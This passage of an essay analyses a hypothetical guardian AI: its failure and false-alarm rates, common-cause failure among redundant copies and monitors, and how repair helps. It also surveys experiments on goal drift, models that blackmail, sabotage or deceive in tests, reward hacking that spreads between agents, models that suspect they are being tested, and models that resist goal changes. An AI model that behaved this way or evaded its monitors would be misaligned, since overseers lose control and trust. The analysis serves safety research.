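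Another reason for hope is Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. The paper argues, however, that the gravest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. A guardian AI has the same drawback, so the calculation should include *h*.

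The paper mentions that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage these risks, but does not explore this. Its model can still be used to estimate how reliable the entity would have to be. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries. If it then falls to 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 16 extra centuries of human life. If it falls only to 1% a century, the same cut is worth about 1.6 extra centuries. A permanent guardian with a failure rate of 0.01% a year has about a 1% chance of failing each century, so the 1.6 figure would apply even if the guardian removed every other danger.

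The break-even condition also assumes that the guardian's failure is as bad as the catastrophe it prevents. A worse failure would be one in which the guardian used its robots to keep people in misery forever. If someone judged this ten times as bad as extinction, the guardian would have to fail a tenth as often to break even, or about once in 5,600 years. A much milder failure would be one in which the guardian stopped working. The world would then return to the old risk *r*, provided people had kept their other defences. So anyone who quotes a failure rate for a guardian should also say what kind of failure they mean.

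### A hundred false alarms for each real threat

Suppose a guardian reviews a million projects a year, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly stops 1 harmless project in 10,000. It will stop about 100 harmless projects for each real threat. Even if it never misses a threat, about 99% of the people who protest that it has made a mistake will be right.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is excellent for a single project, but it gives poor results over many projects because real threats are so rare. Over 200 years, this guardian would stop 20,000 harmless projects and 200 dangerous ones. To stop only one harmless project for each dangerous one, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

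A higher threshold of suspicion would achieve this, but the guardian would miss more threats. A standard model can be used to calculate how many. Each project gets a suspicion score, which averages 0 for harmless projects and 5 for dangerous ones. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The guardian stops every project that scores above the threshold.

| False-alarm rate (illustrative) | Harmless projects stopped per million | Chance of missing the dangerous one |
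|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 40% |

If the makers count a missed threat as a million times worse than wrongly stopping a project, they should set the threshold at 2.5. The guardian would then stop about 6,200 harmless projects a year and miss the dangerous one 0.6% of the time. A guardian that stops thousands of harmless projects could therefore be working as its makers intended.

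If better evidence raised the average score of dangerous projects from 5 to 6, a guardian with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would miss about 1% of them rather than 10%. But the people behind a dangerous project have a strong incentive to make it look harmless, which pushes its score back down.

Waiting for more evidence also takes time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve System, derive a formula for this delay in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which studies AI agents that trade, write code or deal with customers under automatic monitoring. If a monitor checks an agent every Δ seconds, it takes on average Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/*D*) seconds to raise the alarm, where α is the permitted false-alarm level and *D* measures how much information each check provides.

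In an illustrative example, a monitor checks a trading agent ten times a second and is set to a false-alarm level of 1 in 1,000. It detects trouble after about 3.5 seconds, well before the 20 seconds the agent needs to break its borrowing limit. At a false-alarm level of 1 in a million, detection would take about 7 seconds. If the monitor checked only every 30 seconds, detection at the original level would take more than 17 minutes, too late to be useful. A guardian watching a suspicious laboratory faces the same problem over a longer period, because each extra week of observation makes a wrongful raid less likely but leaves another week in which a real weapon could be moved out.

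### Why extra copies help less than they seem to

Running several copies of the guardian seems like an easy way to make it more reliable. If three copies each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Engineers have long known that this figure is usually far too optimistic. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, describe the most widely used correction, the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause shared with all the other parts. If three copies each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³. When *p* is one in a hundred and β is a tenth, the first term is one in a thousand and the second is less than one in a million. The system is therefore about a thousand times more likely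 to fail than it would be if the copies failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (illustrative) | Chance that all three copies fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

More copies would barely change these figures, except in the top row. With β at a tenth, even a hundred copies would all fail together about one time in a thousand. A tenth is realistic for ordinary machinery, since Jones (2025) reports in a NASA conference paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, that common causes typically account for about one in ten failures. He also finds that when common causes are significant, adding more than two or three identical units usually achieves little.

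Copies of a guardian would probably share more of their failures than redundant parts of ordinary machinery do. Rausand advises looking for similarities between the parts, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. Copies of one AI could run in different places, but they would share nearly everything else on the list. The checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process their signals. No comparable checklist exists for copies of an AI. Even for conventional software, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) note a lack of data for estimating shared failures in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*.

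The model can't represent a shared cause that makes only some of the parts fail. But two out of three AI copies could surely fail for the same reason, for instance if both had read the same misleading report and outvoted the third.

Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers and keeping the parts separate. This can be worth doing even if it makes each part less reliable. Three identical guardians that each have a 1% chance of failing and share 10% of their failures would all fail together about once in 1,000 trials. Three guardians of different designs that each have a 2% chance of failing, but share only 1% of their failures, would all fail together about once in 4,800 trials.

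These calculations all assume that the system is safe as long as one copy still works. That is reasonable for brakes and for a guardian that fails by doing nothing, but wrong for a guardian that fails by attacking someone. If one corrupt copy can start a war, three independent copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption, give about a 3% chance of war, and each additional copy raises that chance.

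The effect of extra copies therefore depends on how many of them must agree to order a raid. Suppose each of three independent copies misses 10% of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If any one copy may order a raid, the group will miss only one threat in 1,000 but raid about 300 harmless projects in every million. If all three must agree, wrongful raids almost disappear, but the group will miss about 27% of threats. Shared errors weaken both benefits. If all three copies share a tenth of their false alarms, they will still agree to raid about 10 harmless projects in every million.

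Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for monitors. If the monitors' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging *N* monitors' readings reduces the error variance to ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N* times that of a single monitor. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce it to 60% and a million monitors to about 50%. The monitors share errors because they read the same source. If all five check one activity log, an attacker can mislead all of them by forging it.

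They treat a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose AI on which developers build many products) as a separate danger. If thousands of trading agents run on the same model, one fault in it can affect them all at once, and adding agents does not reduce the risk. Identical copies of a guardian could have both problems, since they share their weights and might all rely on the same forged satellite image.

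Some threats are invisible to any number of similar monitors. In one example, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations, but none records what the agent destroys. The agent can switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main version of a program without changing the count. The remedy is to add one monitor that checks what is being deleted, since any number of additional monitors that only count operations would miss the same switch.

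### Protection that raises the stakes

A guardian could also do harm by succeeding for a long time before it fails. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so with it she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

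They apply this to AI with four premises: a safety failure will happen at some point; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result; safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure; and people should not do what they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They exempt measures that don't make a tool more dangerous over time, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

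A guardian that only delays an AI disaster could make it worse. Suppose the damage from such a disaster doubles every ten years. If the first disaster would have come in year 10 and a guardian delays it until year 50, it will do 16 times as much damage. In the meantime, the guardian will have prevented the smaller accidents that might have taught people to be careful.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. This amounts to expecting the failure rate *h* to fall fast enough that the total risk over all time stays small, as it does when the rate halves every century. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits reliability. They add that safety needs precision while destruction does not, and that even if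 the two were evenly matched, chance fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead.

The point about fallible people seems the most serious for a guardian. If human error keeps *h* above some minimum, however low, the guardian is certain to fail eventually. But if *h* is 1 in 100,000 a year, the guardian would last 100,000 years on average, and one with a 200-year term would almost certainly complete it without failing. The first premise is therefore much weaker for a temporary guardian than for a permanent one.

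Other defenders of safety would rather limit the damage from an AI's harmful actions than prevent those actions. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to release. They doubt that such measures could keep up with a very powerful AI, since it is easier to cause harm than to counteract it. Using the analogy of a rock climber, they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell.

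The paper's "holists" object to judging a policy only by the first disaster. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and people can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first disaster is then larger. The paper replies that this example assumes the later attacks will happen regardless, whereas a small AI disaster might lead people to prevent a large one. Holists can also argue that people learn from failures, or that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. The paper doubts that people could apply the lessons fast enough, and considers the bet on AI's benefits too speculative.

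There is also reason to doubt that the argument counts against every guardian. Chalk helps a climber go up, while a guardian like Goertzel's Nanny forbids other AI systems to climb at all. But such a guardian must itself start high on the cliff, so the danger is already great on its first day. Consensus-1 fits the analogy better because it lets AI development continue under a speed limit.

The damage a failure can do also has a maximum, or close to one. Once a failure would kill everybody, delaying it by a century can hardly make it worse, and gives people another century of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the point where a failure could be fatal, but they note that an AI could do worse than kill everyone. Their argument is therefore strongest while AI failures are still survivable, when a guardian that hid every small failure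 would do the most harm.

### What repair is worth

The calculations so far have mostly treated every failure as permanent. If people outside the guardian notice and fix a share *c* of its faults before the damage becomes permanent, the rate of permanent failures falls from *h* to (1 − *c*)*h*.

| Share of faults that others repair (illustrative) | Lasting failures per year, if *h* is 0.1% | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
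|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A guardian that fails once in a thousand years can therefore meet the 99% target if people can repair 99 of every 100 faults. Without repair, it would have to be a hundred times more reliable. Repair also raises the break-even failure rate. The guardian that had to fail less than once in 560 years could fail once in 56 years if people repaired 90% of its faults.

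Repair also makes false alarms less harmful. If an appeal court reopened 95 of the 100 harmless projects within a month, the guardian could keep a low threshold for suspicion while doing lasting harm to only five of them. An appeal would not help projects whose buildings the guardian had already destroyed.

Repairing failed copies helps mainly against independent faults. Suppose each of three copies fails at 1% a year. If nobody repairs them, the chance that all three will have failed after a century is 25%. If someone repairs each failed copy within a month, the chance that independent faults disable all three at once in that time falls to about two in a million. Regular repair of stored data works for the same reason. But if a shared fault has a 0.1% chance each year of disabling all three, the chance that this happens within the century is still nearly 10%, and people or a different kind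 of system would have to make the repairs because no working copy would be left.

Nagaraj and Lee consider an irreversible event that is complete the moment it begins, such as a payment that an AI agent can't recall. If the event occurs at random at a rate of Λ a year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − exp(−Λ*T*), however many monitors are watching. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the event takes no time and that monitoring does not affect its rate, but the assumption is realistic for some actions. Nagaraj and Lee recommend making the agent unable to take the dangerous action, as trading firms do when they block oversized orders before they reach the market.

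They also point out that a compulsory delay or a confirmation step makes it possible to stop some irreversible actions. If a guardian had to announce a raid 48 hours ahead, people would have time to object, provided they could notice a mistake and respond before the raid. The delay would also give a real bomb-maker two days to escape, so a guardian might need different rules for slow and urgent threats.

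People's ability to make repairs can decline. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat recovery as a separate barrier between a severe disaster and a permanent loss, and warn that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions. They also describe how people could permanently lose control without a sudden disaster, if institutions came to depend so heavily on AI that they had no realistic way back. A successful guardian could cause this by leaving human inspectors with nothing to do. Suppose *h* is 0.1% a year. If people can always fix 99% of faults, the chance of a lasting failure over 500 years is 0.5%. If that share falls steadily from 99% to 50% over the same period, the chance is about 12%.

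Repairing a guardian also requires access to it, which a thief could use to capture it. If a guardian goes wrong at a rate of 0.1% a year and access lets people fix 90% of its faults, access prevents lasting failures at a rate of 0.09% a year, or about 1 in 1,100. Access is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of capture by less than that.

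## Experiments on whether today's AI systems hold their values and err independently

Nobody can test a guardian AI yet, but researchers can measure some of the things its reliability would depend on by testing today's language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and power most AI agents. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear mainly on whether an AI's values are stable, whether it has internal factions, and whether several AI overseers would catch one another's mistakes.

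### Goal drift during a long task

Developers usually set an AI agent's goal in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before everything else the agent reads. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents still follow that instruction much later. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment firm, with orders either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each share suited only one of the two goals. Over the simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, none of which ordered them to change goals.

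An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right shares when left alone, but only 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to reduce emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

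The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. A guardian might be persuaded in the same way by a moving letter about the patients whom a banned technology could save, even though a bribe would mean nothing to it.

The agents found it harder to change course than to stay on it. In another version of the experiment, they had to pursue profits as a means to their real goal of cutting emissions, notice when they had made enough money, and then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of chasing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of profit-seeking. By the end of those quarters, its transcript was more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of words) long, roughly the length of a novel.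 The agents consistently drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought. A guardian that drifted in the same way might stop raiding laboratories once an epidemic was over but leave its old bans in force.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Context length alone did not seem to explain it, because most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless token repeated thousands of times. When they instead replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, agents that saw more nonsense drifted further. This suggests that an agent tends to continue patterns in its own past replies, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

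Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. All of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the tests with shares.

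This matters for succession because a new version of a guardian would inherit its predecessor's case files and precedents. If the old version had been drifting for fifty years, those files would be full of examples of drift.

Some of the measured drift was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini often fell short of a perfect score until the prompt stated that "the whole budget" included shares the firm already owned. The makers of a guardian could remove such confusion only where they had foreseen it.

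In one experiment, some models held their original goal too firmly. After 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to change the goal from profits to emissions, but the standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. In a guardian, this would be a failure of correctability, because it would not follow new orders from the people in charge. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length did much better, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

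The same team built a second test, set in a hospital emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, and most recovered even after taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini. The team suspects that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. A low drift score is reassuring only if the agent's goal is good, because the score measures only whether the agent keeps that goal. In this test, a perfect score requires treating an insured patient with a sprained wrist before an uninsured patient who is dying.

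### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

The goals in these simulations came from a prompt, whereas a guardian's deepest values would presumably come from training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied trained values at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their main test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could get its way by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of runs.

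The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material brought it down to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

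That is the most encouraging result here for stable values, because teaching reasons appears to help values carry over to new cases more than teaching answers does. A guardian's values will have to carry over to cases its makers could not imagine, since nobody can train it on the dilemmas of the twenty-third century.

In the same work, however, training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. A guardian's makers could produce the same result by accident if they kept fixing whatever problems they found in testing. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its values depended partly on the name and were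 not very secure.

Seven months after this study, Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in notable unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey works on the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside its models. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods on older models in fictional dilemmas, which cannot cover everything a newer model might do at work.

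Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. An inspector who examined only the last stage of a guardian's training could therefore misjudge its values.

A guardian that kept learning would also have to keep its values through every later round of training, and the evidence on whether AI systems can do this conflicts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which a model called o3 learned to consult written rules against deception. The rate at which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But some of the deception returned after further training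 that rewarded only performance, according to The Decoder's news report on the work, *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived later training by reward. The models and methods differ, so neither result shows what would happen over hundreds of updates.

In one experiment The Decoder describes, researchers planted in a model the secret goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then tried to train it out. The training suppressed the goal, but carefully chosen prompts brought it back. If a dishonest engineer hid an instruction in a guardian while building it, an honest engineer who took over later might not be able to remove it completely.

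Theory predicts that a capable agent will try to protect its goals from change, and there may be early signs of this. The LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes act with later checkpoints (versions saved during training) in mind, and sometimes describe these as future versions of themselves. A model that did this might try to pass on its current goals to those versions. This habit would protect a guardian's sound values from drift, but it would protect unsound values just as well.

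### Whether different models make different mistakes

Consulting a second AI protects against one guardian's errors only to the extent that the two fail for different reasons, as the beta-factor model shows. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often different models give the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
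|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some pairs of models were almost duplicates. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using one to check the other would have provided very little protection.

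More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, the study's regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Being from the same company adds only two percentage points. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to get independent guardians from rival companies, since any guardian worth having would be very accurate.

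However, the questions may explain part of the pattern. Strong models seldom miss an easy question, so a larger share of the ones they do miss probably have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is mistaken, two models that agree on a "wrong" answer may both be right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting answers by comparing each pair of models with a baseline estimated from all the other models. It also measures how often both models in a pair are wrong, out of all the times that at least one is. This measure is closer to what a guardian's makers need to know, because two overseers that rarely fail at the same time are useful even if they give the same wrong answer when they do.

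A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models erred independently and were each right 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), their majority would be wrong on only about 0.4% of questions, compared with 15.7% for the actual vote.

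For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but no rule for combining the votes could pick it out. A council of AI guardians might similarly have a dissenting member who is right and no way for the others to tell. If the council published such dissent, human judges could use it as a signal to look more closely.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges and counted another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Each judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes they had in common, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company. It also gave stronger models too little credit, because it rejected their correct answers wherever its own were wrong. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Goel and colleagues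 (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and studied how this makes AI judges favour models that resemble them.

If an AI inspector somewhat weaker than the guardian reviewed the guardian's raids in this way, it would approve the mistaken raids that it would have ordered itself and object to some correct ones that it could not understand. However, the judges in the study only compared answers, so an inspector that could examine the guardian's evidence and reasoning might do better.

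A third dataset suggests how people might fare if they appealed from one AI to another. Twenty models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted various jobs, and Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of that agreement is justified, because some applicants are unsuitable. But if one AI mistakes a scientist's harmless project for a dangerous one, the next AI will probably make the same mistake.

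### Misconduct that spreads between copies

A guardian can develop factions only if copies of the same AI start behaving differently from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that seeing what other copies do can be enough to cause this. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded his designs and predictions before each one. Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, so their agents had identical weights.

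Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The rules forbade tricks to get past the test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, meant making the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

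When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | Agents who cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
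|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. In an earlier experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't shown the sentence. The lone agents who cheated seem to have read a description of how the marking worked as permission to cheat.

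Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating, because a rejected cheat still shows them how to do it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. A warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 when the cheat was not recorded as accepted. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was recorded as accepted. An honest copy of a guardian might therefore need to object before the other copies approve a bad precedent.

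Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one programming problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share at that point was 12%.

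On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating evidently depends on the task, and two problems are too few to estimate how often it would happen.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the other important exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which shows that a model can resist this kind of pressure. However, Vaid cites a study of other tasks in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it would be rash to assume that any one company's models are immune.

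Each cheating agent was solving its own problem, and may just have learned from its neighbours that honest code fails and a certain trick works. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The cheating agents had no common aim and made no plans against the honest ones, so they were not a faction. But the experiments undermine the idea that identical copies will stay united because they are identical, since within a few rounds copies of the same model were breaking a rule in one part of a network and keeping it in another.

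They also give some support to the proposal by Finnveden and colleagues that fresh copies should supervise experienced ones. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. Resetting an agent therefore removed most of the bad influence, at least when it inherited only the notes.

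### From a few hours to a few centuries

The longest drift simulations are about as long as a novel, and the networks ran for five rounds. Neither comes close to testing a guardian in its second century in power, when its makers are dead and the world has changed. The agents also faced simple choices, such as profits against emissions, in which their instructions made the right answer clear, whereas a guardian would have to decide what counts as a threat.

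Even a perfect score proves little about rare failures. As a rule, *n* trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 3/*n*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 clean runs therefore show only that its purchases drift in fewer than about 1 run in 80. The 84 honest reports from Claude Opus 5.5 imply a cheating rate below about 1 in 28. The 3,055 honest agents would imply a rate below 1 in 1,000, but they all worked on the same problem, so they are closer to a few trials than to thousands. To be reliable for a thousand years, a guardian would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year, while facing many temptations each year.

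Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 and a smaller model often speculated that they were being tested. The Decoder reports that deception increased when the researchers removed such thoughts from the models' written reasoning. The fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore partly reflect the models' suspicion that they were being tested. In other experiments, OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about its situation could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in a test. A model could also recognise a safety test but misjudge which behaviour would earn a reward.

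Written reasoning may become less informative as well. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thoughts. Researchers who repeat these experiments on later models may have to examine a model's internals to find out why it acted as it did.

An optimist can point out that some of these faults have shrunk quickly. Arike's agents drifted under pressure that barely affected the models Menon tested less than a year later. Kutasov's team reduced misconduct in its dilemmas from 22% to about 1% with a modest amount of well-chosen text. A guardian would come after many more rounds of such work, and its makers would have far more reason to be careful than a chatbot's makers.

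A pessimist can reply that the faults come from how these systems work. Language models learn by continuing patterns in text, and the ability that lets an agent learn a task from a few examples also lets it copy bad behaviour from its predecessor or from other agents around it. Developers also train their models on much the same data, which may be why competing models share so many errors. If a guardian were a larger system of the same kind, it might resist every pressure its developers had tested and still give way to an unfamiliar one.

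In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

Newer models clearly drift less under direct pressure, which supports the optimist, but better models also seem to err less independently, which supports the pessimist. Suppose progress cuts each model's error rate from 10% to 1%, while the share of errors that two models have in common rises from half to nine-tenths. Both models would then be wrong together about 0.9% of the time instead of 5%, so the world would be safer. But the second model would catch only a tenth of the first model's errors, down from half, so safety would depend almost entirely on the first model being right.

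## The record of false alarms and wrongful enforcement

The longest experiments on language models cover a few hours of work, but governments have for decades run systems that watch for trouble and act on it. Official inquiries have examined two kinds in detail, nuclear early warning and automated welfare enforcement. Early warning systems look for a single threat, and one mistaken response could be catastrophic. Welfare enforcement systems make hundreds of thousands of small accusations. Both kinds regularly got their facts wrong, which fictional guardians rarely do.

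### Three nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Software testing NORAD's computers had simulated the attack, and the simulation got into the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

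Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the response in a memo to President Carter, included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. But the radars and satellites, which also fed the command posts directly, were working normally and showed no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the mismatch within a minute. They settled the matter in under six minutes by Brown's account, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

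A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the Senate, says the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their planes and start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980) reports that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

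The officers had reason to doubt the warnings because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the alert lasted about 33 minutes. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the timeline and finds that NORAD judged the data false at 2:40 a.m. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a more serious conference, and a command plane took off in the Pacific. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. A software patch failed to catch the error, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

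One famous story may be about either alarm. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dated this to November 1979, but Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says the November alarm started shortly before 9 a.m., and Podvig connects the call with June 1980.

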